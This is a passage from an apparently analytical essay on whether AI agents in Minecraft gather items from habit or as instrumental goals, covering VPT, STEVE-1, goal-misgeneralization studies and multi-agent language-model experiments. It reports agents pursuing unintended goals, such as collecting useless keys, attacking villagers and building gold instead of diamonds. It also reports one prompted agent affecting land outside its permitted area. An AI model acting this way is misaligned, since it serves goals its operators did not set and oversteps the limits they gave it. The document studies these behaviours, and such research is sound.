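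### Why STEVE-1 ignores what it isn't asked for

Part of the reduction in unrequested collecting comes from a formula that the designers added. Without it, STEVE-1 often ignored its instruction and played as VPT would. The formula, called classifier-free guidance, compares how strongly the model favors each action with the goal and without it:

$$\text{score}(a) = (1+\lambda)\, f(a \mid \text{history, goal}) - \lambda\, f(a \mid \text{history})$$

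Here f is the model's raw score for an action, before the scores are converted to probabilities, and λ sets how strong the effect is. The formula raises the scores of actions that the goal makes more likely and lowers the scores of those it makes less likely.

Suppose an unprompted agent has a 60% chance of chopping a tree and a 40% chance of walking past it, and the instruction to explore changes this to 50% each. With λ at 6, the value the team used for written instructions, the chance of chopping falls to about 8%. The formula amplifies the goal's effect but can't create one, so STEVE-1's restraint is evidence that its goals influence its collecting. But the size of the drop partly reflects the team's choice of λ.

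The comparison also involves two different models, STEVE-1 and VPT. STEVE-1's own play without a goal would be a better baseline than VPT's. STEVE-1 can play this way because it trained without a goal a tenth of the time.

STEVE-1's behavior on goals that do need materials suggests that it mostly collects what the prompt depicts. When Lifshitz and colleagues asked it to build a tower or make wooden planks, it almost always failed. When they first asked it to gather dirt or logs and then switched to the final task, it succeeded 50% of the time with the tower and 70% with the planks. An agent that gathered materials because its goal needed them wouldn't have required the first prompt. After more training, STEVE-1 did sometimes gather logs and build a small tower without that prompt, but Lifshitz and colleagues think this was because its goal clip showed a tower made of logs.

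STEVE-1 mostly collects what it is told to collect. It doesn't collect wood when told to break a flower, and it usually doesn't collect dirt when told to build a tower. Its training goals were at most ten seconds away, so it had little opportunity to learn longer sequences in which early steps serve a later goal.

STEVE-1 also sometimes collects the wrong thing. When the goal was to break leaves, it broke wood more often. That could be a habit from VPT, or it could happen because leaves grow next to trunks. Lifshitz and colleagues link other errors to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike those of its training. For example, given a clip of someone punching a cow, STEVE-1 may run to and punch the nearest animal of any kind. An experimenter who saw an agent gather wood on the way to a flower would need to rule out goal misgeneralization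 before calling the gathering a habit.

### Looking for a cave

One of the cleanest no-items tasks comes from a competition called BASALT, which ran in 2021 and 2022. It asked teams to build agents for four Minecraft tasks that are easy to describe but hard to turn into a reward. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, give the rules for the task of finding a cave. The agent starts on a plain and has three minutes to get inside a natural cave, without digging down from the surface. Once inside, it ends the game itself. A torch or a pickaxe would normally be handy in a cave, but here the agent has no time left to use one. (The other three tasks supply materials for the job.)

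Human judges watched pairs of videos from the same world and chose the better player. In 2022, the best team's cave agent scored 0.56 on a normalized scale, while two human experts scored 1.94 and 2.52. A version of VPT trained on recordings of the task scored −0.43, and an agent that acted at random scored −1.80. Results were similar in 2021, the competition's first year. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best agents clearly beat the organizers' baseline agent but found caves far less reliably than people do.

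The judges' form wasn't designed to record what agents did instead of finding a cave. According to *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), which describes the data from the 2022 competition, judges compared which player found a cave, moved efficiently, searched well, noticed caves, recognized when it was in one and seemed more human. The form had no question about whether either player stopped to chop a tree. In one sample comment, a judge praised a player for visiting many new places and complained that the other "went AFK", meaning that it stood around without searching or collecting anything, as if nobody was at the keyboard.

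The clearest recorded case of collecting items instead of searching for a cave comes from a human player. OpenAI paid people to demonstrate the tasks, and 5,466 of the recordings are of the cave task. Milani and colleagues note that in one of them, the player seems to just play Minecraft, "making stone tools and such". They found it by checking the most unusual recordings, so it is little evidence of how often people do this, but it shows that a person can follow the usual opening of the game even when that doesn't help with the task.

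The average cave recording lasts one minute, barely enough time to make a crafting table, so an agent that learned from these recordings would have very few examples of wood gathering. If it then walked past every tree, it might only be copying the demonstrators, just as another agent might copy a habit of chopping trees.

Some teams also made design choices that made collecting unlikely. The 2021 winner removed every action except movement from the demonstrations before training its navigation on them, so that part of the agent never learned to chop. The 2022 winner combined a version of VPT trained on the cave recordings with a separate program for spotting caves. The runner-up looked up the most similar moment in a human recording and copied what the person did next. If any of these agents collected no wood, that would be weak evidence that it had worked out that wood was useless.

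Without running any new games, researchers could use BASALT's published data to count how often each player hit a tree during the cave task and compare that with the number of trees it passed. The data includes the videos that judges compared, from 17 players including the random agent and the two experts, and the human demonstrations record every key press and mouse movement.

### Goals given as clips and pictures

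A video clip can specify a goal more precisely than a few words can. *GROOT* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an agent that watches a short video of someone playing and then tries to do the same kind of thing in a different world. The paper's explanation starts with a case that is ideal for testing a goal that needs no items. A player stands in a grassy area with an axe, facing a tree. Some players would chop the tree, and others would walk around it to explore. They have the same view and tool but different goals.

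The team tested GROOT with a clip of tree chopping, a clip of hunting and a clip that joined the two. They placed it in a forest to count the wood it gathered and on a plain to count the animals it killed, with ten games for each measure. The combined clip was about 60% as effective as the matching single clip, so the agent split its effort between the two tasks in the clip.

Wood that GROOT gathers in the forest after being shown a hunting clip counts as unrequested collecting. But hunting is an imperfect control, because it also produces items such as meat and leather, and a forest may have few animals. A clip of someone walking past trees would be better, though researchers would need to choose it carefully because Cai and colleagues found GROOT quite sensitive to the choice of clip.

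In *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents*, Cai, Mu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an agent on about 100,000 generated tasks. The agent saw a picture of the scene from another viewpoint, with the target object marked, and had to approach an object, break it, interact with it or hunt an animal. The training raised its average success rate from 7% to 28%.

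The approach tasks need no items. The agent begins roughly 20 or 60 blocks from the target and gets a reward only for the outcome. Discounting shrinks that reward the longer the agent takes, so stopping to chop a tree reduces it and has no benefit. This should weaken any habit of chopping the agent started with, but the training also includes a penalty like VPT's for departing from imitated behavior, which would help preserve the habit. Counting the logs the agent collects in these tasks before and after reinforcement learning would show which effect was stronger. Cai and colleagues focus on success rates, which don't distinguish an agent that got lost from one that stopped for wood.

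The same limitation applies to SIMA 2, a 2025 Google DeepMind agent that uses a Gemini language model to follow instructions in many 3D games. DeepMind tested it in MineDojo's version of Minecraft, which wasn't among its training games, and judged it by how often it completed its tasks. SIMA 2 would suit a no-items test because it can follow varied instructions and describe what it intends to do. An experimenter could compare that description with the wood in its inventory.

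### Language-model agents with other goals

Language-model agents should be the easiest to test, because changing their goal takes only a new sentence. But the instructions given to Voyager, its later building version and the EviCraft agents all steered them towards items.

Social goals have a different problem, which is that agents may need items for other reasons. In Project Sid, large groups of language-model agents lived together in Minecraft, and a group that has to survive and cooperate for a long time has many uses for food and tools. If an agent chats with its neighbors and also collects wood, the wood may be for a house, for trade or for a role that its prompt gave it. A short conversation at a fixed spot, with trees nearby and no other task, would be a better test because the agent could complete its goal without collecting anything.

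A fair version for language-model agents would also need a prompt that leaves out Voyager's hints about wood and better equipment. The software should make walking somewhere as easy as mining, or the agent might collect logs because that takes less code.

### The missing experiment

VPT and STEVE-1 come closest to a direct test, but neither includes all the comparisons needed to separate requested, habitual and goal-directed collecting. A better experiment would use the same agent in worlds that have trees, a cave, a lake and a stone cliff near the starting point. It would start each game in the morning on the peaceful setting, with an empty inventory and a limit of five minutes. Seven instructions would be enough:

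| Instruction | Requested collecting predicts | Habitual collecting predicts | Goal-directed collecting predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No logs | The default number of logs | No clear prediction |
| Gather wood | Many logs | At least the default number | Many logs |
| Enter a cave, which ends the game | No logs | About the default number | No logs |
| Walk as far as possible | No logs | About the default number | Few or no logs |
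| Swim in the lake | No logs | About the default number | No logs |
| Tunnel 15 blocks into the cliff | No logs | About the default number | About three logs |
| Make a wooden pickaxe | No logs, so it fails | About the default number | About three logs |

The tunnel is the most informative of these goals because it isn't an item and doesn't strictly require one. Breaking a block of stone takes about 7.5 seconds by hand and a little over one second with a wooden pickaxe. A tunnel two blocks high and 15 long means breaking 30 blocks, which takes nearly four minutes by hand and about 35 seconds with the pickaxe. Making the pickaxe takes a minute or so, so the player still finishes far sooner with one. An agent that gathered wood for the tunnel but not for the cave would be treating wood as an instrumental goal, even though nobody had mentioned wood.

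Simply counting logs would favor agents that happened to pass few trees, so the experimenter should divide the logs by the number of trees that came within reach. One measure of habit is

$$H = \frac{L_{\text{cave}} / T_{\text{cave}}}{L_{\text{none}} / T_{\text{none}}}$$

where L is the number of logs the agent gathered and T is the number of trees it passed, either while looking for a cave or with no instruction. If H is close to 1, the goal made no difference to how the agent treated trees. If it is close to 0, the goal almost stopped the collecting. The count should include logs that the agent later crafted into something else, which a look at its final inventory would miss.

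The experimenter would also need to check that the agent understands each instruction, using a separate set of games on a treeless plain. If the agent finds caves there but chops trees when they are available, a failure to understand can't explain the chopping. Throwing out the games in which the agent failed would be a mistake, because an agent that spent four minutes chopping trees would fail to find the cave as a result, and removing those games would remove the evidence.

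The number of games matters because collecting varies so much from one game to the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of δ logs between two instructions, at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter needs about

$$n = \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

games per instruction, where σ is the standard deviation of the number of logs. The interval for STEVE-1's "get dirt" instruction implies a standard deviation of about five blocks. If logs vary as much, detecting a difference of one log takes 400 games per instruction. With ten games, as in STEVE-1's tests, an experimenter could reliably detect only differences of about six.

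Playing 400 five-minute games for each of seven instructions would take about 233 hours. OpenAI's 2022 test of captioned VPT took 583 hours, so the playing time required can't be what has prevented the experiment.

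## What agents do when they already hold the item

An experimenter can give an agent the item it was about to collect instead of changing its goal. If the agent starts with enough logs for a crafting table, a goal-directed agent should make the table right away, while a habitual one should still walk to a tree. This test works even on agents that take no instructions, such as the version of VPT that OpenAI trained to make diamond pickaxes.

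### Supplying the item as a devaluation test

Adams and Dickinson devalued food by making rats ill, but researchers can also let a rat eat until it is full, as *Predictive representations* (2024) explains. Giving an agent logs is more like feeding the rat than making it ill, because the agent can still use logs but doesn't need more of them. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes two other ways to run the test on a machine. The experimenter can set the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. Supplying the item is simpler, since the experimenter doesn't need to change the reward or use an agent that understands language.

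The test can also make a numerical prediction. If a goal takes n logs and the agent starts with s of them, a purely goal-directed agent should collect

$$c(s) = \max(0,\ n - s)$$

more, while a habitual agent should collect the same number whatever s is. An agent that normally chops four logs and starts with two should therefore chop two more. Trying several values of s would be more informative than trying one.

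Neither result is conclusive. An agent that keeps chopping may have a use for the extra wood. VPT, for instance, earned a reward for each of its first eight logs. An agent that stops may be following a habit that depends on what it is holding, as a model that copies people might. Stopping rules out only the simplest kind of habit, which ignores the inventory.

### Logs, an iron pickaxe and a diamond

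*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports that VPT, without intervention, nearly always starts by going to the nearest tree and chopping four logs, which it then uses for crafting. The researchers wanted to know what makes the agent stop chopping and make a crafting table, so they gave it enough logs at the start.

On the first try, the agent ran around briefly, opened its inventory, picked up the logs with the mouse, dropped them and went off to find trees. The team hadn't been recording, so they tried to reproduce the behavior, which took over 500 more episodes. In most of the other episodes, the agent crafted with the logs and continued its task.

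These episodes are the best evidence that VPT's early collecting depends on what it already holds. Long training made Adams's rats press the lever out of habit, and VPT had over 230,000 hours of game time in reinforcement learning alone, so it could have formed a similar habit. If it chopped trees at the start of every game regardless of what it held, it would have done so in most of these episodes.

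Dropping the logs was a rare lapse that happened to come first. If the agent did this in one game out of 100, the chance of going 500 games without seeing it would be under 1%. The agent may have dropped the logs by accident, which can happen when a player closes the inventory while an item is attached to the mouse pointer. Once the logs were gone, looking for a tree was the right thing to do.

Jucys and colleagues don't report how many more logs the agent chopped after using the ones it was given. Four logs are enough for the whole route to a diamond pickaxe if the agent finds coal, so a count of the logs it chopped later would have shown whether it stopped collecting them or just postponed it.

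In another test, the team gave VPT an iron pickaxe and put it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. The diamond would earn about 20 times as much reward as a log. The agent chose the tree in the first run and the ore in the second. VPT's choices are partly random, so after only two runs, its true chance of choosing the tree could still be anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

Choosing the tree also made some sense. An agent with an iron pickaxe still needs a crafting table and two sticks to make a diamond pickaxe. The table and sticks take two logs, so both choices helped with the goal. Taking the diamond first was better, but chopping one log beforehand would delay the diamond by only about three seconds and reduce its discounted value by about 6%. A better test would also supply the table and sticks, so that the agent needed no more wood.

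Jucys and colleagues call these experiments anecdotes, like those in books about surprising animal behavior. They compare themselves to a biology lab with a single rat because they studied only one trained copy of VPT, released in 2022. Another copy trained from a different random starting point might play equally well but react differently to an odd situation like this.

### A villager mistaken for a tree

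The team also looked at what VPT treats as a source of wood. It sometimes attacked villagers in brown clothes who stood under leaves, but the villagers ran away and the agent stopped attacking. So the team held a villager in place with four invisible blocks and put leaves and logs above it. VPT attacked the villager most of the time and punched it to death in roughly 30% of episodes.

VPT seems to recognize wood by something like a brown upright shape under green leaves. Researchers mapped which parts of the picture influenced the agent most, and it appeared to rely more on a distant tree's leaves than on its trunk. In one episode, it attacked a villager and then opened its inventory, as it normally does after attacking a tree, although the inventory was empty.

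This is a mistake about what the villager is, so it reveals little about whether VPT gathers wood for a purpose. An agent with a perfect plan for its logs could make the same mistake. VPT keeps punching for an oddly long time, though. The game registers at most two punches a second on the same creature, so the 20 or so punches needed to kill a villager take about ten seconds, compared with about three seconds for a log. VPT's memory covers only 6.4 seconds, so by the end it may have been unable to tell how long it had been punching.

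Jucys and colleagues also triggered the attack by changing the activity inside VPT's network. They recorded one layer's activity when VPT faced a tree, subtracted its activity in an empty field, and added three times the difference back to the layer while VPT played. VPT then kept punching the air even with no trees around. When they subtracted the difference instead, VPT didn't punch a tree directly in front of it. This is a crude control, because adding the signal also left VPT unable to do things it could do before. Still, the result fits the idea that seeing something treelike is enough to make VPT start chopping.

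The agent's probability of attacking was often above 99.99% in front of a real tree, but lower in front of a villager. When the team blocked every attack with a probability below 99%, the agent left the villager alone and still chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe. It then got stuck trying to dig through grass.

The team also briefly tried STEVE-1. When they told it to chop trees in a village, it ran to a house and spent several minutes destroying it. This is less clearly a mistake, because village houses often contain logs.

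### Six seconds of memory

VPT takes three to ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe when it succeeds, but it can look back at only the last 128 frames. By the time it searches for diamonds, it has lost the frames in which it chopped its first tree. It can still follow the sequence because the items it carries record its progress, and the bar at the bottom of the screen shows some of them. If there is a stone pickaxe but no iron one, the next step is probably to find iron. Once the agent has made the iron pickaxe, the items on screen indicate the step after that.

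This is only part of the explanation, since VPT performs well when items are in unusual slots, including ones it can see only with the inventory open. Jucys and colleagues therefore looked at which past frames influenced it. The network attended most to the last three or four frames, plus a few key frames from further back, including ones showing a dirt block breaking, a cobblestone block breaking, and the message that appears when a player makes a stone pickaxe. The researchers suggest the key frames help it recognize which part of the task it is on, but call this speculative.

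In another test, VPT played with no memory, seeing only the current frame. It barely reached a tree, chopped a single log and couldn't craft anything. So it needs its six seconds of memory, though perhaps mostly for controlling the mouse and keeping an action going. It had also never trained without memory, which would make the test harder.

An agent that works like this can skip steps without planning ahead. It reads its progress from its inventory, so if it is given logs, it continues from the step after gathering them. The same mechanism could explain why an agent occasionally looks for a tree anyway. Players who have just entered a new world almost never have four logs, so the inventory would be a cue to craft, while the untouched landscape would be a cue to find a tree.

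### Keys that open nothing

A simpler game shows what can happen when an agent has never had more of an item than it could use. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to explore mazes containing keys and chests. The agent picks up a key by walking over it and opens a chest by walking into it, which uses up a key. It earns a reward only for opening chests, so keys are useful only as a means to that reward.

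The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. After the agent had trained for 200 million steps, the researchers reversed the ratio. The agent then went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. This wasted time and lowered its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys it already held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

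One more key is useful only if

$$\text{keys held} < \text{chests left}$$

In training, the agent needed every key, so it had no reason to learn to collect only the keys it needed. Collecting every key worked just as well and was probably easier to learn. VPT was trained on videos of people playing with all sorts of inventories, and it was rewarded only for its first eight logs. That may be why it handled its supplied logs better, though the two agents differ in many other ways.

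The agent collects extra keys habitually but flexibly, finding its way through unfamiliar mazes to reach them, as if an instrumental goal had become a final one. Langosco and colleagues describe the behavior but don't report how many surplus keys the agent collected.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result with shields, which protect an agent from monsters while it gathers apples. An agent trained on 25-step games kept collecting shields in longer games, and got more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step games. Training on 100-step games, which included times when no monsters were left, fixed the problem.

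### Teaching an agent when to stop

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the keys-and-chests game and measured how many keys the agent carried. Most of their training mazes had three keys and ten chests, and the test mazes had ten keys and three chests. With ordinary training, the agent collected too many keys unless at least about 10% of the training mazes had plenty of them. Training needs to include both kinds of maze, because agents trained only on mazes with plenty of keys did badly when keys were scarce.

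The researchers also tried choosing mazes by regret, which is the gap between the best possible score in a maze and the agent's own:

$$\text{regret} = V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{agent}}$$

An agent that wastes time on useless keys has high regret in mazes full of keys, so training should give it more of them. The difficulty is knowing the best possible score. These are the results for the most flexible method, which also creates new mazes by editing old ones:

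| How training chooses mazes | Result with plenty of keys |
|---|---|
| At random | Overcollects until about 10% of training mazes have plenty of keys |
| By regret, using the best score seen so far | Worse than choosing at random |
| By regret, using the true best score | Avoids overcollecting even when only one original maze in 100,000 has plenty of keys |

The version in the middle row fails because an agent that chases keys rarely scores high in a maze with few chests, so the best score seen so far is too low and the agent appears to be doing fine. The last row relies on a program that solves each maze exactly, which nobody could write for Minecraft.

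Training an agent on a new goal doesn't necessarily remove its preference for an old one either. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 96 agents to reach one kind of colored shape in a maze and then another. When the agents were offered pairs of objects, features of the first goal still influenced their choices, even when those features had played no part in the second stage of training. VPT also trained in stages, but it received no reward for collecting wood while learning from videos, whereas Brown and Young rewarded their agents for reaching the first object.

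### Language models and useless items

A language model can learn what a key is for without practising on millions of mazes, but it can still pick up a key it has no use for. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B moved through small mazes that it could see in full. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Without the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Most of its moves still followed a shortest path, but 75% of the moves that didn't were toward the key.

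In another maze, with two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, GPT-OSS-20B picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in only 71% of runs, compared with 76% in the same maze without a key. Overall, the model mostly treated the key as a means to an end, but it was biased toward taking the key even when it was useless. GPT-OSS-20B is a small model from 2025, and stronger models may do better.

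The same test is harder to interpret for language-model agents in Minecraft, because their prompts often specify what to do with items they already have. *S-Agents* (2024) describes a team of such agents whose planner is instructed to consider its inventory, including the case where it already has more supplies than it needs. If that planner skips a tree because it has enough logs, it may just be following instructions.

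## What language-model agents gather over long runs

Most of the experiments so far gave agents minutes to play, or an hour or two at most. In a longer run, an agent has time to stockpile resources, lose items and decide which to replace, and drift from one goal to another.

### Four agents and a dragon

In October 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that four agents had killed the Ender Dragon, the closest thing Minecraft has to a final boss. Each agent ran on the Gemini 4 Argon model and controlled one player by writing short Mineflayer programs. A one-paragraph objective told them to defeat the dragon by any means that survival mode allows and to share the work however they liked. They also had general advice, such as to check results and keep notes, but no strategy for the game. Faldor and colleagues counted 2,783 programs and 605 deaths in the 27 hours and 14 minutes between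 the first program and the dragon's death.

The objective doesn't mention any items, but an agent can't reach the dragon without them. The dragon lives in a separate dimension called the End, and the way in is a portal that opens when all 12 slots in its frame hold an Eye of Ender. Making an eye takes an ender pearl, which players get from monsters called Endermen, and blaze powder, which comes from monsters in the Nether. The team first reached each step at these times:

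| Time | Step | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | Stone tools | Mining iron |
| 14 minutes | Iron tools and a bucket | Better mining, and carrying water or lava |
| 1 h 4 min | Flint and steel | Lighting the Nether portal |
| 1 h 42 min | Nether portal | Reaching the Nether |
| 2 h 57 min | Nether fortress | Finding blazes |
| 3 h 6 min | Ender pearls | Half of the recipe for an eye |
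| 4 h 17 min | Blaze rods | Blaze powder, the other half |
| 10 h 43 min | Eyes of Ender | Finding and opening the End portal |
| 13 h 33 min | The End | Reaching the dragon |
| 26 h 34 min | Last of ten crystals destroyed | Stopping the dragon from healing |
| 27 h 14 min | Dragon killed | The final goal |

The items in the table were instrumental, since the agents gathered them for the next step. But almost any agent that kills the dragon has to take roughly this route, so the table is mostly evidence that the team was competent. The table also covers only steps that lead to the dragon, so it leaves out anything else the agents picked up along the way.

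Five and a half hours in, the team had 15 ender pearls in a shared chest. The portal takes 12 eyes, which are made from the pearls, and an eye can shatter when a player throws it to locate the portal, so three spares is a sensible margin. The agents also treated the finished eyes as valuable. When one agent drowned while carrying all 12, two agents told a teammate exactly where the eyes were and when they would vanish, and the teammate collected them with two and a half minutes left.

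Diamonds are harder to explain, because no step in the table requires them. In the first 15 minutes, the agents divided up the work: one scouted for food, beds and flint, one smelted iron and made tools, one prepared the portal, and one went down to look for diamonds. The team had some within two hours. Getting them may have been good planning, since diamond armor and swords help in a fight. The agents could also have been following the routine of human players, who usually get diamonds before they go after the dragon. Faldor and colleagues don't describe what the team did with its diamonds or count its logs and ingots, but they recorded every program and its output, so someone could still work out how much the team gathered and never used.

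### Dirt instead of a pickaxe

The best evidence of goal-directed collecting comes from the fight with the dragon, which killed the agents 69 times. For about seven hours they made no progress because crystals on top of tall obsidian pillars kept restoring the dragon's health. About 21 hours in, one agent pointed this out and proposed that a player stack dirt to climb up beside a pillar, punch the crystal, and dig back down by hand, which required no pickaxe. The team destroyed all ten crystals over the next four hours and 40 minutes.

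The agent chose dirt, about the easiest material in the game to get, whereas an agent that climbed the tech tree out of habit would have gone back for better tools. Players can dig dirt by hand in the Overworld and bring it to the End, where the ground yields nothing without a pickaxe. Dirt is also no great loss to a player who keeps dying. Human players often use dirt to climb, so the agent may have remembered the trick rather than invented it, but it collected the dirt to solve the problem it faced.

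The agents were just as unsentimental about what they carried and about staying alive. When the dragon got stuck, all four jumped into the void within six minutes, so that the game would unload the empty End and reset the dragon. Anything a player is carrying when it falls into the void disappears for good. Bostrom's thesis predicts that agents will usually preserve themselves and their resources because both are useful. Here a death cost little and helped with the goal, so the agents chose to die. (Human players use this shortcut too.)

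The researchers also accidentally ran something like a devaluation test, because the session continued for about a day after the dragon died, when the goal no longer gave the agents any reason to gather. The agents had been running about 100 programs an hour before the dragon died, and they ran only 56 in total afterward. Agents that gathered out of habit would have had no reason to slow down so much. But Faldor and colleagues don't describe what those 56 programs did, and the software around the agents may have stopped prompting them for new programs once they reported success.

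This was a single run, the team's first, so it isn't enough to establish how often the setup would work or whether another team would have thought of dirt. It was on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill, which reduces the need for food and armor. The model also started with extensive knowledge of Minecraft, and Mineflayer reported ore behind solid rock. These two conditions make gathering easier, but they don't explain why an agent would settle for dirt. The more serious limitation is that the run had only one final goal, so it can't show whether the same items would be useful for most other goals.

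### Project Sid: 320 kinds of item

The company Altera gave its agents several goals. *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes groups of 10 to over 1,000 of these agents in Minecraft. Each agent has about ten modules that run at once, including ones for memory, talking and choosing goals, and a central controller makes the main decisions. Most of the modules rely on a language model, and GPT-4o gave the best results.

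The project's best-known figure comes from a test in which 49 agents together obtained about 320 types of item in four hours, around a third of all the types in the game, before the total leveled off. They got their first diamonds after about 30 minutes. But the researchers had told every agent to be an explorer and gather items, so the agents were collecting because they had been asked to.

The leveling off probably happened because the agents ran out of new items they could get, not because they had enough. The goal had no upper limit, so a capable agent would have kept going. These agents couldn't see, and their poor sense of space made it hard for them to find their way around. The measure also wouldn't show stockpiling, because it counts item types, and an agent's thousandth log adds nothing to that count.

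The figure is also the combined total for all 49 agents. In a shorter test, agents that started too far apart to meet obtained an average of 17 types in half an hour. Some found fewer than five and the best found 30 to 40, mainly because some started in areas rich in resources and others in caves. Where an agent starts can therefore change the number of types it finds several-fold, even when its goals are the same.

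### What the villagers gathered

The goals in *Project Sid*'s social experiments had less to do with items. Thirty agents with identical personalities started in a village and played for 20 minutes. Their shared goal was to survive together and create an efficient village. Every five to ten seconds, each agent looked at what the others were doing and considered whether to change its subgoal. The agents soon settled into roles such as farmer, miner, guard and artist.

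The agents' actions matched these roles. Farmers gathered seeds and prepared land, artists picked flowers, and guards crafted fences. If the agents had all been collecting from habit, their actions should have differed little between roles. The comparison is partly circular, however, because the researchers inferred each agent's role from the subgoals it had written for itself, and those subgoals also guided its actions.

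The setup also encouraged gathering by starting every agent with a memory of where to find a forest, a pasture, farmland, and a cave with coal, iron and diamond ore. The prompt for choosing subgoals forbade building because the agents couldn't do it well, which removed one of the main uses for wood and stone.

One comparison comes close to testing for a convergent instrumental goal. Ahn and colleagues reran the village twice, once with the goal of creating a military society and once with the goal of creating an artistic one, and changed nothing else. Scouts and strategists appeared only in the military village, and curators and collectors only in the artistic one. If both villages gathered wood at about the same rate and used it for different things, wood would have been instrumental to two very different goals. But the published comparison covers only the roles, not how many logs each village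 gathered.

Another experiment measured how willing agents were to give items up. Every two minutes, 25 agents received a signal to put 20% of their belongings into a community chest, as the village's constitution required. An agent that gathered nothing between collections would lose two-thirds of its inventory in five rounds. The agents contributed about 20% even though nobody enforced the law. In one run, they later voted for a lower rate of 5% to 10%, and contributions fell to 9%. Any urge they had to hoard was evidently too weak to override an instruction. This is fairly weak evidence that they had no such urge, since language models are trained to follow instructions.

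The closest thing to habitual collecting appeared in a simulation with 500 agents. The researchers had a language model summarize what the agents were trying to do, and its list of themes included "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", which it described as an over-reliance on particular resources. The label is a language model's interpretation of the agents' behavior, with no count attached, so it doesn't prove that they collected logs out of habit. They may have had a good reason to collect them. The sample agent for this simulation started with 16 diamonds, ten iron ingots and no wood, and a player with that inventory needs only logs to make a pickaxe, an axe or a sword.

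Ahn and colleagues say their agents "lack robust innate drives", such as survival, curiosity and community. The instrumental convergence thesis doesn't depend on such drives, but it does depend on an agent being able to pursue a goal, such as a thriving village, long enough to gather food and timber for it.

### Fifty agents run out of trees

The start-up investor Y Combinator and the company Olam Labs later ran a similar experiment with much stronger models. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes 50 agents, all running on GPT-6.1 Sol, that spent three hours in a survival world with the goal "Build a thriving civilization". They could message one another and write files on a shared machine.

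Within 90 seconds, the 50 agents had cut down nearly every tree within reach of the starting point. The researchers call them "fixated" on harvesting wood, but each agent may have done what makes sense for a player working alone. A lone player needs three logs to get as far as iron tools, so 50 players working separately would take 150 logs, or about 30 small oaks at four to six logs each. As a group, they needed far less wood because they could have shared crafting tables and tools.

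The agents then changed their approach. One called Ada had become the leader, apparently because its name came first in the directory, and it wrote a settlement plan that addressed the shortage of wood. Ada told the agents to protect and replant saplings and to spread out instead of all harvesting the same area. Another agent delivered 29 oak logs to a communal chest. Ada also warned against building more storage than the colony needed, and in a later memo agents were told not to craft more buckets because some already existed. These instructions suggest that whoever wrote them took existing stock into account. Counts of what each agent gathered before and after the instructions would be better evidence that the others followed them.

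Food soon became more important than wood. Of the run's 34 deaths, 22 happened during the first night, and the survivors spent much of their time in crowded shelters. They rationed their food instead of fighting over it. An agent called Ines kept a list of who was hungriest and approved withdrawals from the chests, even a single cooked cod for one agent whose food level had fallen to 3 out of 20. Other agents fished, planted wheat and made fertilizer from bones. According to 快科技's *50个AI代理在《我的世界》建文明* (2026), a Chinese news report on the experiment, four agents spent 11 minutes deciding who should be in charge of fertilizing one wheat field.

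After the third night, Ada told the colony to stop all optional digging, building and distant scouting, and to wait in closed shelters for short tasks. This was a strange order for a colony trying to build a civilization. Y Combinator points out that an agent that died lost only the equipment it dropped. A player who dies also returns with full health and a full food bar, so a starving agent could have left its belongings in a chest, died, and come back fed.

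The dragon team used death in much this way, and its players died about 24 times as often per hour of play. The goals probably explain some of this difference, but not all of it, because the two experiments also used different models and software. Players can kill the dragon no matter how many times they die. But a civilization whose members keep dying doesn't seem to be thriving, so the agents may have treated survival as part of the final goal. In that case, hoarding food and staying indoors were less foolish than they look.

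In a separate contest over resources, ten GPT-6.1 Sol agents played Bed Wars against ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents. Bed Wars is a team game in which players defend their own bed and try to destroy their opponents'. The contest gives little information about what agents would choose to gather, but a fault in the tools affected whether they could gather at all. *研究揭AI代理群Minecraft困境* (林, 2026) reports that the fault stopped agents from breaking blocks. The GPT agents diagnosed the problem and shared a workaround, while some of the Claude agents concluded that blocks couldn't be broken. An agent that believes this won't gather materials, even if it needs them.

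### Diamonds that cost nothing

The agents in all of these runs had to work for their materials, but the language model in *Diamonds are Not All You Need*, a hackathon project by Michael Andrzejewski and Melwina Albuquerque, could create them with Minecraft's commands. One command, fill, creates up to 32,768 blocks of any kind at once, so the agent had no use for wood, pickaxes or mining. Its prompt described it as an all-powerful god whose sole purpose was to produce diamonds and fill a fixed area 100 blocks wide, 100 long and 320 high with them. This takes about 100 fill commands at the maximum size.

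Early versions of the agent filled chests with diamonds, attached diamonds to creatures, affected land outside the permitted area and crashed the game. Andrzejewski then told the agent to use only the fill command, and for the first five to ten actions it created solid diamond blocks, as he wanted. In several trials, it switched to diamond ore at about the 14th action. By the 22nd action of the run he describes, it was filling an area with gold ore. Over the next 20 actions, it moved on to building what looked like a castle of gold, glass and end stone, although it was still prompted to maximize diamonds.

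Gold is useless to an agent that wants only diamonds and can make them without using other resources, so collecting it can't be instrumental. The prompt asked for diamonds "in every way possible", which makes the switch to diamond ore defensible, since the ore contains diamonds, but no reading of the prompt covers gold.

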